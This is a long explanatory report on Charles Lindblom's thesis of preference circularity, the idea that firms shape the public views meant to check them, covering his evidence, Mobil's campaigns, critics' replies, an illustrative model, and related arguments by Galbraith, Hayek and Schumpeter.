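# Preference circularity: how firms shape the public views meant to check them

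## How citizens are supposed to control business

Preference circularity occurs when those the public is supposed to control shape the preferences the public would use to control them. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom described it in *Politics and Markets* (1977) as a possible flaw in democracies with market economies. Citizens in these countries can check a firm by refusing to buy from it or by voting for a government that passes laws to bind it. Both depend on what citizens want. If firms strongly influence what citizens want, through advertising, the press, teaching materials or campaign money, then part of the control that citizens seem to exercise over firms is the firms' own influence. The size of that part is a difficult empirical question. The problem now also arises for companies that build AI chatbots, because people judging how governments should regulate such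 a company may get some of their information about it from its own product.

### Purchases and votes

A firm can sell only what someone will buy. If a bakery's bread is bad or expensive, customers go elsewhere, and the bakery must do better or close. Consumers' spending therefore steers what producers make, which economists call consumer sovereignty. This can work even if only some shoppers are watchful. Hans Blokland's 2000 interview, *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, records how Lindblom used to answer students who objected that their parents bought lettuce every week without looking at the price. He told them that a small group of buyers who do look, perhaps 5 percent, is generally enough to keep sellers under pressure. He wondered whether a similarly small group of active citizens might do the same for politics, but added that he was perhaps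 being far too optimistic.

Consumers' purchases give them only limited control over business, however. In Lindblom's account, as Blokland summarises it in *Politics is no Match for Business*, consumers have only a veto. They can decline a product, but the manufacturer takes the initiative in making it. Managers also decide where to put a plant, which technology to use, how to organise the work and what to pay themselves, and buyers have little say in these decisions.

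Voting can reach further than buying, because voters elect representatives who can pass laws on pollution, working hours, mergers or taxes, whether or not any customer would have paid extra for the result. Lindblom thought voting and buying could work together more closely than they do. Under what he called hybrid popular control, consumers would still decide what firms produce, while elected governments would take over some of the decisions about how firms produce it. In the critique *Business and Bureaucracy*, RAND Corporation analyst McNaugher (1980) accepted that such a system could exist but expected it to be expensive. American defence contractors put up with close government oversight partly because many of them have no other customer. A firm with ordinary markets to sell to would want to be paid a lot to give up its autonomy, and the government would need a large staff to check its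 decisions.

Purchases and votes discipline a firm only if the preferences behind them come from somewhere other than the firm. This assumption is easy to miss because it is so natural. An auditor who took her standards from the company she was auditing could not hold that company to account, however diligent she was, and consumers and voters who take their preferences from a firm cannot do so for the same reason.

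Formal theories of democracy build this assumption in. In *The Market and the Forum*, the philosopher Jon Elster (1986) describes how it appears in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's rankings of options into one collective ranking. On his account of the theory, people arrive with their preferences already given, the political process does not change those preferences, and they do not depend causally on which options are available. Elster doubted the last condition. The fox in the fable decides that the grapes are sour because he cannot reach them. A theorist who takes the fox's preferences at face value will conclude that he loses nothing by going without, which seems wrong, because his exclusion produced the preference. Elster wanted to say that such a preference lacks autonomy, though he admitted that he could not positively define the word.

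Popular control of business requires only that firms' part in forming public opinion not be so large, or so hard to answer, that the public ends up judging firms by standards they supplied. Requiring people to form their wishes alone would be too strict, since nobody does. One tradition in political theory, which Elster associates with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, holds that public discussion *should* change what people want, because argument can reduce prejudice and selfishness. Politicians influence opinion too, and Elster notes that the economist Joseph Schumpeter had already insisted that they shape and manipulate voters' preferences.

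### Polyarchy, volitions and the means of control

Lindblom and his Yale colleague Robert Dahl used the word "polyarchy" for democracy as it exists, with elections, free speech and competing leaders, to distinguish it from the democratic ideal and from the direct democracy of ancient Athens. The word does not settle how well such a system works. Manley (1983), a critic who preferred class analysis, used it in *Neo-Pluralism* but warned that it mixes description with praise. The term is useful here because it names the setting in which circularity is a puzzle. Nobody is surprised when dictators manage opinion, but a polyarchy has no general censor, critics can publish, and the opposition can win.

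Lindblom also distinguished two things that are usually lumped together as "what people want". A preference, in the narrow sense, is a simple taste, such as liking tea more than coffee. A volition is a considered judgement about what should be done, such as that the state should break up a monopoly or that a city should ban cars from its centre. A person can learn which drink she prefers by trying both. To form a view on the monopoly, she needs facts about prices, some guess at what would happen after the break-up, and a sense of what is fair, and she has to rely on other people for most of this. Volitions are therefore more open than tastes to both influence and improvement. Purchases mostly express preferences and votes mostly express volitions, but shopping decisions can express volitions too, as when a shopper boycotts a clothing brand over its factories.

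Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* reduces the ways people control one another to three basic means: authority, exchange and persuasion. Under authority, people accept someone else's right to direct them, as taxpayers do with the tax office. Under exchange, one person offers another something in return for acting. Persuasion changes what people believe or want, so that they do what the persuader wishes without a command or payment. Customers control firms through exchange, and the law controls firms through authority. Firms can in turn use persuasion on customers and voters, influencing the wishes behind both purchases and laws.

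Lindblom did not always treat persuasion with suspicion. He described Cuba and Mao's China as "preceptoral" systems, which in principle relied on education and persuasion instead of coercion and markets. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books called this naive in July 1978, pointing out that elsewhere in the book Lindblom counted control over the means of persuasion as a form of power, both in advertising and in state propaganda. The reviewer seems to be right, and the problem of circularity depends on treating such control as power.

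### Policy by small steps and many bargains

Lindblom (1917–2018) was an unlikely critic of polyarchies, having spent two decades explaining why they work rather well. He grew up in Turlock, California, where his parents' grocery store went bankrupt in the Depression, and trained as an economist at Chicago. Premfors, Zucker and Blokland (2018) report in *Charles Edward Lindblom, In Memoriam* that the University of Minnesota, in his own words, fired him, and that economists at Yale also found him too unorthodox. He moved into political science there, wrote *Politics, Economics, and Welfare* (1953) with Dahl, and later served as president of the American Political Science Association. He wrote the 1977 book late in his career, and in 1990 he extended its argument to how societies impair their members' ability to think about social problems.

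*The science of "muddling" through* (Lindblom, 1959), Lindblom's best-known early work, is a short article on how officials make decisions. It asks the reader to imagine an administrator responsible for inflation. The textbook method would require him to rank every relevant value, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, then list every possible policy, including abolishing all markets and removing all controls, and calculate which one does best. Nobody has the knowledge or the time for that. A real administrator takes a simple goal such as stable prices, perhaps with one or two others, compares a few options that differ slightly from present policy, and repeats the process when the results come in. Improving policy through small, repeated steps is called incrementalism. Blokland points out that it differs from conservatism because small steps can follow one another quickly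 and add up to a large change.

An official who ignores most values may violate some of them. Lindblom answered that other people look after those values. Pal's *Assessing incrementalism* quotes his claim that every important interest has a watchdog, so that bargaining can secure "a more comprehensive regard for the values of the whole society" than any one planner could. Lindblom called this process partisan mutual adjustment, in which many groups pursue their own aims, respond to one another and arrive at a policy that none of them designed. He compared it to a market. On this view, if the parties negotiating over the future of livestock farming represent animals and the natural environment poorly, the government should strengthen the groups that speak for those interests and let the bargaining continue.

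The argument belongs to pluralism, the theory that power in a polyarchy is spread among many competing groups. Pluralists accepted that resources were unequal, but they held, in Manley's summary, that most people have some source of influence and that no single source, such as money, brings excessive power. Lindblom's work of the 1960s likewise suggested that no group had an extraordinary advantage in bargaining, and that if a group gained one, a new group would generally form to restore the balance.

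He gave this up in the 1970s. In a new 1976 preface to their joint book, he and Dahl wrote that they had been wrong to treat business as one interest group among others. Its role, they said, was "qualitatively different from that of any interest group" (quoted in Pierson 2015, *Goodbye to Pluralism?*). Manley thought the two men were now trying to hold incompatible positions, since they deplored the system's results while defending the slow, piecemeal politics that produced them. His criticism has some merit, but one part of the earlier theory can hold without the other. If one group dominates the bargaining, there is no assurance that the bargains reflect the values of the whole society, but large reforms still require more knowledge than anyone has.

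The idea of a watchdog for every interest also has a weakness that has little to do with money. A group forms to defend an interest when enough people see that interest as theirs and think something could be done about it. If they have learned to see a situation as natural, no such group forms, and an observer of the bargaining will see no conflict and no loser.

### Deference to business and influence over opinion

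Lindblom's 1977 critique has two parts, which readers often merge. The first is what he called the privileged position of business. Governments lose elections when unemployment is high, but in a market economy they cannot order firms to invest or hire; they can only make it attractive. An official who understands this will defer to business without being bribed or threatened, because business "simply needs inducements, hence a privileged position in government and politics". Blokland gives the example of the Tesla factory that opened near Berlin in 2022, with 12,000 jobs planned at the start. Leading politicians in the state of Brandenburg courted the company's head, Elon Musk, and set about arranging permits, roads and water for the site, while many local residents fought the project by legal and political means. The politicians also had to convince those residents, but they were so willing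 to help because of the prospect of investment and jobs. The second part, circularity, concerns whether business shapes the opinions of the citizens who are supposed to control it. Business can hold a privileged position even in a country where the public is hostile to it, and circularity could exist where the government had no need of private investment. The rest of this report covers only circularity, though the two are hard to separate in practice because a law that favours business may result from either.

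### The four links of the circle

A full circle has four links in sequence. A firm, or business as a whole, has a motive and the means to influence opinion. Its messages reach people. Those messages change people's volitions. Policy then follows the changed volitions. The circle fails if any link is missing, and evidence for one link does little to establish the next.

Motive and means are the easiest to establish. Firms have money and an existing organisation, which Lindblom thought nearly as valuable. Citizens who want to campaign must first find one another and then use their spare time, while a company can assign the work to its staff. Pierson cites figures for the United States from the political scientist Lee Drutman. For every dollar that labour unions and broad-based groups such as environmental and consumer organisations spent on lobbying, corporations and trade associations spent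 $22 in 1998 and $34 in the most recent data Drutman had. Lobbying is aimed at officials, however, so these figures show what business can afford, not what it spends on influencing the public.

A message has reach when people encounter it, even in a changed form. An advertisement that a company pays for has no reach if nobody reads it, but a fact or phrase the company supplies can reach people through a newspaper or a neighbour long after anyone could say where it started.

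It is hard to show that a firm's message changed people's volitions, because that requires knowing what the same people would have thought without it. A poll taken afterwards cannot establish this, since many people may have agreed with the firm already. A message may also succeed by keeping opinion where it was when events would otherwise have moved it, and in that case polls show no change.

Political scientists disagree about how far policy follows the public and how far it follows organised money. Pierson reports that most studies of the American Congress had found little sign that campaign contributions or lobbying change how members vote. He also cites a study of the US Chamber of Commerce, which found that a united business community was not especially likely to win on the issues that reached the agenda. He thinks these researchers looked for influence in the wrong places. Many of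 his colleagues instead regard voters' views as a strong constraint on what politicians can do. If they are right, firms that shape public opinion can also influence the laws meant to control them, so a firm that wants a friendlier law has good reason to try to change the public's views. If politicians can safely ignore the public, a firm could change many people's minds and gain little from it.

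## Lindblom's argument that popular control runs in a circle

In *Politics and Markets*, Lindblom started from the observation that few people ask for redistribution, stronger control of monopolies or a vote in how companies are run. Yet many voters would gain from a more equal distribution of income, and most employees work for managers they cannot vote out. As Blokland reconstructs the argument, Lindblom expected business and the electorate to clash much more often than they did. One reason they did not, he suggested, was that business people influence the elections, parties and debates through which citizens try to control them.

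### Unequal means of persuasion

Companies have more money for politics than other groups do, and they get it differently. A union or an environmental group spends what its members gave it, while executives spend company funds, which they control only because they run production. Michael Walzer, the political philosopher who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, noted that the officers of the oil company Mobil had presumably not used their own money to pay for one of its political advertisements. A driver who buys petrol may therefore help pay for opinions she rejects.

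Executives also find it easier to reach officials because they already meet ministers to discuss plants, permits and subsidies. Lindblom wrote that when they turn up as citizens with political opinions, nobody, including the executives themselves, notices the change of role. He thought unions had less prestige as well as less money, while the values employers promote, such as property, order and harmony, resemble those of the middle classes who dominate politics.

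Unequal resources need not produce unequal influence over opinion. Two rich companies that campaign on opposite sides of a question may cancel each other out and leave the public better informed. Lindblom therefore needed a reason to think that companies do not offset each other in this way on the most important questions.

### Grand issues and secondary ones

Lindblom accepted that business people disagree about a great deal. A steelmaker may want a tariff on foreign steel that a carmaker opposes, and each will pay to publicise its side, so citizens hear a real argument on secondary issues like this one. But he thought firms agree on the grand issues, which include private enterprise itself, the autonomy of corporations, the distribution of income and wealth, and the close cooperation between government and business. They share an interest in leaving these as they are, so they promote the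 same view, and none of them will pay for a campaign against it.

In Lindblom's account, business pursues the shared interest in two ways. It presents its influence as an ordinary part of democracy, describing companies as one interest group among many and private enterprise as essential to democracy. It also tries to keep the grand issues off the public agenda, which is easiest when people do not see them as problems with alternative solutions.

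Lindblom thought that most of this reached citizens through news stories, films, editorials, speeches and conversations, and that only a small part carried the name of a business. The Harvard Crimson (1977) described how Mobil sent cartoons to about 5,000 local newspapers, which could print them free of charge. One showed a shop assistant explaining a new game, in which the player has to get oil out of the ground and to market through a maze of federal, state and local restrictions. Mobil deliberately left off anything that would connect the cartoons with the company, and most of the papers that ran them did not tell their readers the source. A reader who knew it could have discounted the joke, as she would discount an advertisement.

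The message also rarely has to change anyone's mind. Lindblom believed that people learn from childhood to accept the existing economic order, and that its institutions become "standards against which the correctness of new policies and institutions can be tested". Someone who proposes worker control of factories must then show that it is compatible with private enterprise, while nobody has to show that private enterprise is compatible with democracy. According to Walzer's review, Lindblom also believed that habits of deference surviving from earlier regimes had helped postpone a clash between democracy and capitalism. He also gave an explanation based on social class. People who want to rise, or want their children to, have good reason to adopt the views of those who can help them. These views tend to favour property and corporate autonomy, so business has many allies it does not pay.

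This part of the argument is plausible, but the more of the public's conformity Lindblom explained by inherited deference, the less of it he could attribute to what firms did. If churches, schools and parents had already taught respect for wealth, a company's messages may add little to it. He might have answered that deference would fade if nobody renewed it. That is a reasonable guess, but testing it would require a society in which businesses had stopped trying to influence the public.

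### His evidence and his qualifications

One of Lindblom's two main pieces of evidence is the narrow range of opinion on economic questions. He called it an extraordinary fact that masses of voters "vote very much like their elites" and demand so little for themselves. He contrasted this with the large changes in attitudes to sex, marriage, manners and dress. The comparison rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that people are slow to change their minds about anything. But the two kinds of question also differ in another way, because a couple can try living together unmarried, whereas nobody can try out a different economic system on their own.

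The other piece of evidence is that every polyarchy has a market economy, though many market societies have had authoritarian governments. Yugoslavia was the usual example at the time. If citizens in polyarchies chose their economic systems, one might expect at least one electorate to have chosen central planning. Lindblom raised the possibility that polyarchies are tied to markets because they are not democratic enough to choose anything else. He was careful to hedge this. In the passage that Manley quotes, he wrote that the "mere possibility" that business dominates polyarchy opens up this "paradoxical possibility". Walzer, in his review, stated the conclusion without the hedge.

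The pattern is real but has several possible explanations. Walzer's review also gives a historical one, which is that people who wanted to protect personal liberty from the state favoured both elections and markets, because markets coordinate millions of people without commands from a single centre. Polyarchies have also learned from and traded with one another, so they are not independent cases. Lindblom himself had argued for decades that central planners know too little to run an economy. If he was right, voters who reject central planning may have reached the same conclusion. His evidence is stronger on redistribution, where the benefit to most voters is easier to see and the case against it is less decisive.

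Lindblom also qualified his thesis more than its reputation suggests. He described a closed circle as a possibility that needed serious investigation. He did not think business always got its way, and in 1977 he had the impression that government was slowly gaining authority over it. He described the limits on discussion in polyarchies as much gentler than those under authoritarian rule, and granted that polyarchies had given their citizens a freedom perhaps unmatched in history. He also did not think the circle required a plot. In the 2000 interview with Blokland, he described elites who spread a self-serving message tacitly and eventually come to believe it themselves. An executive who defends corporate autonomy may be sincere, but her sincerity does not affect whether the public hears a balanced argument.

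Lindblom did not always keep to these qualifications. CHISE's *Charles E. Lindblom* quotes the book's claim that, even in democracies, "masses are persuaded to ask from elites only what elites wish to give them". The word "only" makes the circle complete, whereas elsewhere he described it as partial. By 2000 he was telling Blokland that people's preferences were largely the work of elites and that this had completely corrupted the idea of popular control. The partial version is the one worth testing, because a single popular demand that business dislikes would refute the complete version.

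### Mobil's advertisement against the book

On 9 February 1978 Mobil ran a large advertisement, "Business and Pluralism", on the opinion page of The New York Times to attack Lindblom's *Politics and Markets*. Blokland writes that Mobil did not address Lindblom's ideas and merely found it worrying that a Yale professor held them, whereas Walzer took the advertisement to be an attack on the arguments. Lindblom asked the editors to let him reply. They said he could if he too bought an advertisement, which he could not afford. Exxon, another oil company, had been discussing support for environmental policy research at the Yale institute Lindblom directed, but after the book came out it broke off contact without giving a reason. Blokland's source for the Times and Exxon stories is an interview he held with Lindblom in 1998, so both rest on Lindblom's memory, twenty years later, of events in which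 he felt wronged.

The advertisement is good evidence of motive and means. A company cared enough about an academic book to pay for a reply, and it could reach readers on terms the author could not match. But the advertisement is poor evidence for the rest of the circle. Mobil signed it, so it was not one of the anonymous messages that worried Lindblom most, and nobody measured whether it changed any reader's mind. It also failed to suppress the book, which won the American Political Science Association's Woodrow Wilson award.

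Mobil's campaigns met public opposition. In September 1978 its vice president Herbert Schmertz defended the company in the letters pages of The New York Review of Books, where he suggested that his critics resented "poachers" on what had been a hunting ground for liberal ideas (Schmertz, 1978). Mobil even saw itself as shut out of the debate. In *Corporate communications and the free market of ideas*, an article in a gas industry monthly, the company concluded from its attempts to buy television time for its views that the marketplace of ideas was "tightly circumscribed". The complaint has some force, but even a company that cannot buy all the airtime it wants is much better placed to spread its views than a professor without the money for a single page.

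In an internal review, Mobil's public relations staff later tried to work out what their spending had achieved (Mobil, 1981). They cited a survey in which readers of "Observations", the company's paid column, had moved towards its opinions on several energy issues while non-readers had not. They also found that the Times's editorials had moved substantially towards positions Mobil had argued for, though they conceded that they could not prove a direct link. Climate Files, which summarises the review, quotes their view that the changed opinions of leaders had "gradually molded general public opinion". This is close to Lindblom's account of an indirect message. The staff had access to the company's own records, but they also had a budget to justify. People who choose to read an oil company's column may already be more open to its opinions, and the Times's editorial board may have changed its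 mind because energy prices changed.

An experiment can control for who chooses to read. Cooper and Nownes (2004), in *Money well spent*, tested a real ExxonMobil advertisement from the Times, written in the style of an opinion article. It substantially changed how important people considered the issue, but it did not change their perceptions of the company. People who trusted the media more were more likely to be influenced. A single paid message can therefore influence which issues people think about. This differs somewhat from the effect Lindblom feared, which was that business kept issues out of people's minds.

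### Whether business is one actor

Critics objected that Lindblom used the word "business" for two different things: the whole for-profit sector, which includes corner shops and family farms and employs most American workers, and the small group of executives in large corporations whom he described as a dominant elite. David Vogel, a political scientist who wrote several replies to the new critics of corporate power, noted in *Political Science and the Study of Corporate Power* (1987) that, according to The Economist, companies with 20 or fewer employees had created two-thirds of new American jobs between 1968 and 1976. The owner of such a company has no public relations department and may fear a large competitor more than a regulator.

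A dispute over the oil industry in the mid-1970s gives Lindblom a partial answer. The US Senate was considering a bill to break up companies that controlled every stage of the business from the well to the petrol pump. The Texas Observer (1977) described the television and radio advertisements that followed. Texaco showed a man assembling a jigsaw puzzle, each piece a phase of the oil business, and Mobil warned that a break-up would mean less supply and higher prices. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Lobbying by Public Relations*, the National Association of Manufacturers, which represents firms far outside the oil industry, published a booklet on the subject. The Union Oil Company of California bought two-page magazine advertisements that showed the industry as a sliced pie, with its own slice at 2.5 percent. Union Oil campaigned on the side of its larger rivals even though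 a company that small might have welcomed their break-up, which is what Lindblom's account would predict when corporate autonomy is threatened.

The same episode counts against another part of his argument, because the question did reach the Senate. Lindblom could reply that private enterprise was never at stake, since breaking up Mobil would have left several smaller private companies. But then it is unclear whether the bill raised a grand issue or a secondary one. If a question becomes secondary whenever someone succeeds in raising it, no reform could count as evidence against him. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky complained of a similar trap in Lindblom's account of business privilege. Blokland reports that he compared it to Catch-22, because democracy suffers when business gets its way and the economy suffers when it does not. The distinction between grand and secondary issues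 is testable only if it is drawn before anyone knows the outcome. Private ownership of large firms is clearly a grand issue and a steel tariff a secondary one, but many political questions fall between them.

### Whether narrow opinion needs explaining

People may also agree about private enterprise because they have lived with it and think it works. Americans in 1977 could look back on three decades of rising incomes and compare their lives with those in communist countries. Agreement of this kind would be a judgement based on experience, but it would look exactly like the conformity Lindblom described. In their 1976 preface, which Manley quotes, he and Dahl called the American commitment to private ownership "irrational" and said it stopped people thinking clearly. That may be so, but they needed to show it by argument, because the popularity of a belief is no evidence of how people came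 to hold it.

Robert Hessen, who edited the critical collection *Does Big Business Rule America?* (1981), objected to the democratic ideal behind Lindblom's book. In a passage from his introduction quoted on the free-market blog Cafe Hayek, he argues that Lindblom does not object to suppressing economic freedom as long as a democracy does it. If politics decides everything, Hessen thought, it hardly matters whether the dictator is one man or a majority of voters. This description is unfair to Lindblom, who valued markets highly and wanted to combine them with democratic control. Hessen's objection also does not answer the charge of circularity, since even a citizen who wants a large private sphere should want to have reached that view after a fair hearing of the alternatives. But Hessen does identify a respectable reason for voters to refuse more political control of business, so their refusal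 is weak evidence that anyone has manipulated them.

A defender of Lindblom can reply that experience teaches people only about arrangements they have tried. For anything else they depend on writers and scholars, who may depend on business. *More Than Academic Oligopoly in the Idea Market* (1981) complained that business leaders were openly demanding more control over universities that were short of money. It also accused the Du Pont company of trying to suppress a book about it by Gerard Zilg, a dispute that was then in court. The essay is polemical, and a few cases cannot show how many ideas the public did not hear. But if some alternatives had trouble getting into print, experience alone cannot explain the whole pattern.

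A comparison between countries is more informative. Two reviewers noted that the American pattern did not hold everywhere. Cedric Sandford wrote that a British reader in 1979 would find it odd to call business uniquely privileged, given the unions' power over the Labour Party and employment. Alan Wolfe pointed to the strikes and large communist parties of France and Italy. Lindblom had already conceded that conformity was stronger in the United States than in western Europe, but those communist parties are still hard to reconcile with his claim that voters nowhere asked for more planning. Italian business had the same interest in private property as American business but did not produce the same public opinions.

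Blokland thinks later events vindicated Lindblom. British union membership fell from 13 million in 1979 to about 7.3 million in 2000, and Labour drew closer to business. These changes show that organised labour lost power, but not that business had persuaded the voters who elected Margaret Thatcher, many of whom had just lived through a long series of strikes.

### The reforms that business opposed

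The strongest evidence against a tight circle comes from the decade before the book appeared. The United States created the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates safety at work, and Congress passed a series of laws that many companies had fought. McNaugher remarked that many business people would say these agencies already regulated them severely. Some executives were close to despair. The New York Review of Books quoted a pamphlet by M. A. Wright, chairman of Exxon's American subsidiary, who wrote that the life of the private enterprise system was "at stake" and that the oil companies could rely on only two of the hundred senators to share their view of economic truth. The reviewer thought this pessimism was excessive, and Wright had an interest in alarming his readers. Even so, his pessimism is hard to reconcile with the idea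 that business determined what the public thought.

Popular culture was not reliably on the side of business either. In a 1980 report, the Media Institute in Washington found that the fifty most popular prime-time television series portrayed two out of three businessmen as foolish, greedy or criminal, and only 3 percent as doing anything socially or economically productive. Networks that depend on corporate advertising will apparently still broadcast many shows about corrupt executives if viewers enjoy them. But a drama about one crooked boss may leave its audience content with private ownership.

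Vogel defended the pluralist view, drawing on the changing fortunes of business. In this view, as Vogel (1987) describes it in *The new political science of corporate power*, the power of business rises and falls with the performance of the economy, the skill of particular firms, the strength of their opponents and the climate of public opinion. In his longer article, he concluded that corporations have considerable political power but that the ordinary analysis of interest groups can account for it. Much of his case concerned the privileged position of business. He argued, for example, that business people are not the only ones who need inducements to do their work. His reference to public opinion bears directly on circularity, because if business is weak when the public turns against it, business cannot fully control public opinion.

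Lindblom had several answers. He doubted that the new agencies were effective, and thought that companies often controlled or ignored them. If true, this would show that business can defeat the public after a law passes, but not that business had shaped what the public wanted. It suggests the opposite, since companies would not have needed to capture an agency that nobody had demanded. His better answer relies on the grand issues. Laws on smoke and machine guards regulated how private companies behaved but left them private. He expected the public to demand clean air but never ask who should own the factory.

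This defence works, but it leaves Lindblom with a smaller claim. On pollution and safety at work, the public evidently formed demands that business disliked and got at least some of them into law, so any circularity there was weak. It may have been stronger on ownership and corporate autonomy, but the evidence there is mostly public silence, which could also mean that voters were content. Charles Anderson (1978), in *The Political Economy of Charles E. Lindblom*, pointed out that Lindblom's argument about the corporation's privileged power is logically distinct from his argument that the corporation fits oddly with democratic theory. The second argument survives either way, because a company that never influenced a single voter would still make decisions affecting thousands of people who had no vote on them.

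### A model of the circle

Much of this dispute turns on whether policy follows public opinion, and a small model shows why the answer cannot settle it. The model is this reference's own illustration, not Lindblom's, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that everyone's position on a law can be placed on a scale from 0, no regulation of an industry, to 100, very strict regulation. Let *u* be what the public would think without the firms' influence, and *f* the firms' own position. Public opinion as a pollster would find it, *p*, is a mixture of the two:

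p = (1 − s)u + sf

The shaping share, *s*, runs from 0 to 1 and is the weight of the firms' position in public opinion. Policy, *q*, is in turn a mixture of public opinion and what firms obtain by other means, such as lobbying:

q = rp + (1 − r)f

Responsiveness, *r*, also runs from 0 to 1 and is the weight of public opinion in policy.

Suppose that people left to themselves would want fairly strict regulation, so that *u* is 80, while firms want very little, so that *f* is 20. Let *s* be 0.5 and *r* be 0.9. Public opinion is then 50, and policy is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 47. Policy is only 3 points from what the public says it wants, so a political scientist who compared polls with laws would correctly find a very responsive democracy. But policy is 33 points from what the public would have wanted without the firms' influence.

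Substituting the first equation into the second gives the weight of unshaped opinion in policy, r(1 − s). This is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the firms' position has the larger weight, 0.55, even though lobbying accounts for very little of it. Firms could have reached the same policy more crudely. If they had no influence on opinion but *r* were only 0.45, the public would want 80 and still get 47. Everyone could see that gap, and voters would have reason to be angry about it.

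Better polling does not solve the problem. If we know *p*, *q* and *f*, we can calculate *r*, but every value of *s* in the following table is consistent with public opinion at 50, firms at 20 and policy at 47.

| Assumed shaping share (s) | Unshaped opinion this implies (u) | Weight of unshaped opinion in policy | Distance between policy and unshaped opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.90 | 3 |
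| 0.25 | 60 | 0.68 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 0.45 | 33 |
| 0.6 | 95 | 0.36 | 48 |

Following opinion over time does not help much either. If an oil spill raised *u* by 10 points in the original example, observed opinion would rise by 5 and policy by 4.5. The researcher would see policy change almost as much as opinion and might conclude that the public controlled it. So evidence that governments respond to the public cannot refute circularity on its own. Nor can evidence that business often loses in legislatures, such as Mark Smith's study of the US Chamber of Commerce, since lobbying and persuasion are separate routes to the same policy. But none of this is evidence *for* circularity, because the first row of the table, in which firms have no influence over opinion, fits the observations as well as the last.

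If the public agrees with business for its own reasons, *u* equals *f* in the model, and observed opinion is the same whatever *s* is. An electorate that had thought hard about private enterprise and approved of it would give pollsters the same answers as one that had absorbed its views from advertisements. The narrow range of opinion, which Lindblom considered his best evidence, therefore cannot show whether business shaped the public's views.

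The model leaves out a good deal. Real firms do not share one position on most questions, and they adjust what they ask for to what the public will accept, so *f* is not fixed. *s* probably differs from issue to issue; Lindblom in effect claims that it is high on grand issues and low on secondary ones. Unions, churches and politicians also influence opinion, but the model lumps their influence into *u*. It treats a firm's true messages the same as its false ones, although someone who changes her mind because of good evidence has lost nothing. It also assumes that the public has an opinion to measure, but there may be none on a question that nobody has raised.

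The most serious limit is that nobody can observe *u*. No one forms political opinions free of all social influence, an objection Lindblom had to face when he widened his theory in 1990, so there is no uninfluenced electorate to use for comparison. A researcher can estimate *s* for one advertisement over a short period by withholding it from a randomly chosen group and comparing its members with people who saw it, but she cannot do the same for a lifetime of messages about private enterprise.

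## Lindblom's later account of impaired inquiry

Lindblom argued in 1977 that business shapes the wishes meant to control it. But other people shape everyone's wishes, so a theory of circularity has to say which influences weaken popular control and which leave it intact or strengthen it. If every outside influence disqualified a wish, no public could ever control anything, with or without business. If none did, a government that trained its people from birth to adore it would count as popularly controlled. Economists had already argued about a version of this problem for the goods people buy.

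### Galbraith and Hayek on wants that producers create

The Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith asked why rich countries still treated rising output as urgent. The usual answer was that people wanted the goods. Galbraith (1958) argued in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, that this answer fails if producing the goods also creates the wants. He imagined a man whom demons fill every morning with a craving for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. Finding him the goods would be kind. But he might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons" if he had cultivated the demons himself and feeding them only stirred them up.

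Galbraith thought production creates wants in two ways. People see what their neighbours have and want it too, and producers advertise. A later edition of his book put American advertising spending at about $110 billion in 1987, though he granted that not all of it was meant to create wants. He took the success of advertising as a sign that the wants it created were weak, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. He concluded that a society with higher output may be no better off than one with lower output, because it also has more wants to satisfy.

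Friedrich Hayek, an economist and leading defender of free markets, answered Galbraith in a 1961 article, which DiLorenzo (2025) reprints in *Hayek for the 21st Century*. He fully accepted Galbraith's premise, writing that people are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex and learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. But he argued that a learned want can still be important. Nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them, and schools teach children to like poetry. If Galbraith's argument were sound, it would show that literature is worthless.

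Hayek also noticed that Galbraith avoided the word "determine". Galbraith wrote that wants "depend on" production or are its "fruits", which suggests, without stating it, that producers decide what people want. Hayek thought no producer can decide this. Each one tries, but its rivals are trying too, and the consumer still chooses among their offers. Even if each consumer heard from only one producer, the example of other consumers would soon offset the pressure. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer really could determine what people want.

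Hayek clearly has the better argument about learned wants. His confidence about producers is less secure, because it depends on their promoting different things. Cereal makers all want people to eat cereal, but a family will also hear from the sellers of eggs and bread. When the subject is private enterprise itself, there may be no one promoting an alternative with comparable money to spend, which was Lindblom's point about grand issues. The neighbours whose example is supposed to protect the consumer may also have heard the same messages she did.

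Hayek himself believed that a fairly small group could shape what the public wanted politically. In "The Intellectuals and Socialism" (1949), which DiLorenzo also reprints, he argued that journalists, teachers, novelists and other "secondhand dealers in ideas" decide which facts and opinions reach everyone else. He claimed that socialism had never begun as a working-class movement and that intellectuals had long worked to persuade workers to adopt it. Lindblom worried about business and Hayek about the left, but both thought that people with a shared outlook and good access to the means of communication can change a public's mind. Hayek's essay is a useful check on Lindblom because it describes influential persuaders who were often hostile to business.

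The search for wants that nobody has influenced is probably a mistake. Knight (1922), in *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation*, held that wants naturally change and grow, and that an ordinary person chiefly wants "more, and better wants". Such a person welcomes some kinds of influence. A student who asks her teacher what to read has not given up her freedom, but she would have a complaint if the teacher hid books from her or recommended a book because a publisher had paid him to.

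### Schumpeter and Lukes on political wishes

Joseph Schumpeter thought that persuaders have far more scope in politics than in markets. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942; 2006 edition), he wrote that groups with their own interests to advance can, within very wide limits, create the will of the people, so that the will we find in politics is largely "not a genuine but a manufactured will". He admitted in a footnote that genuine volitions also result from past influences, including propaganda, and that the distinction is hard to apply. His examples suggest a more workable distinction, based on how much people can learn from experience. Shoemakers may have helped to create the desire for shoes, but long experience of wearing them teaches people what they want in a shoe. Even a picture of the prettiest girl who ever lived will not keep a bad cigarette selling. Voters rarely learn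 in this way, because they cannot easily try out most political decisions and the effects are hard to interpret. Even in markets, experience may teach people only a little about a product. Smokers could soon tell whether a brand tasted bad, but not whether it would give them cancer thirty years later.

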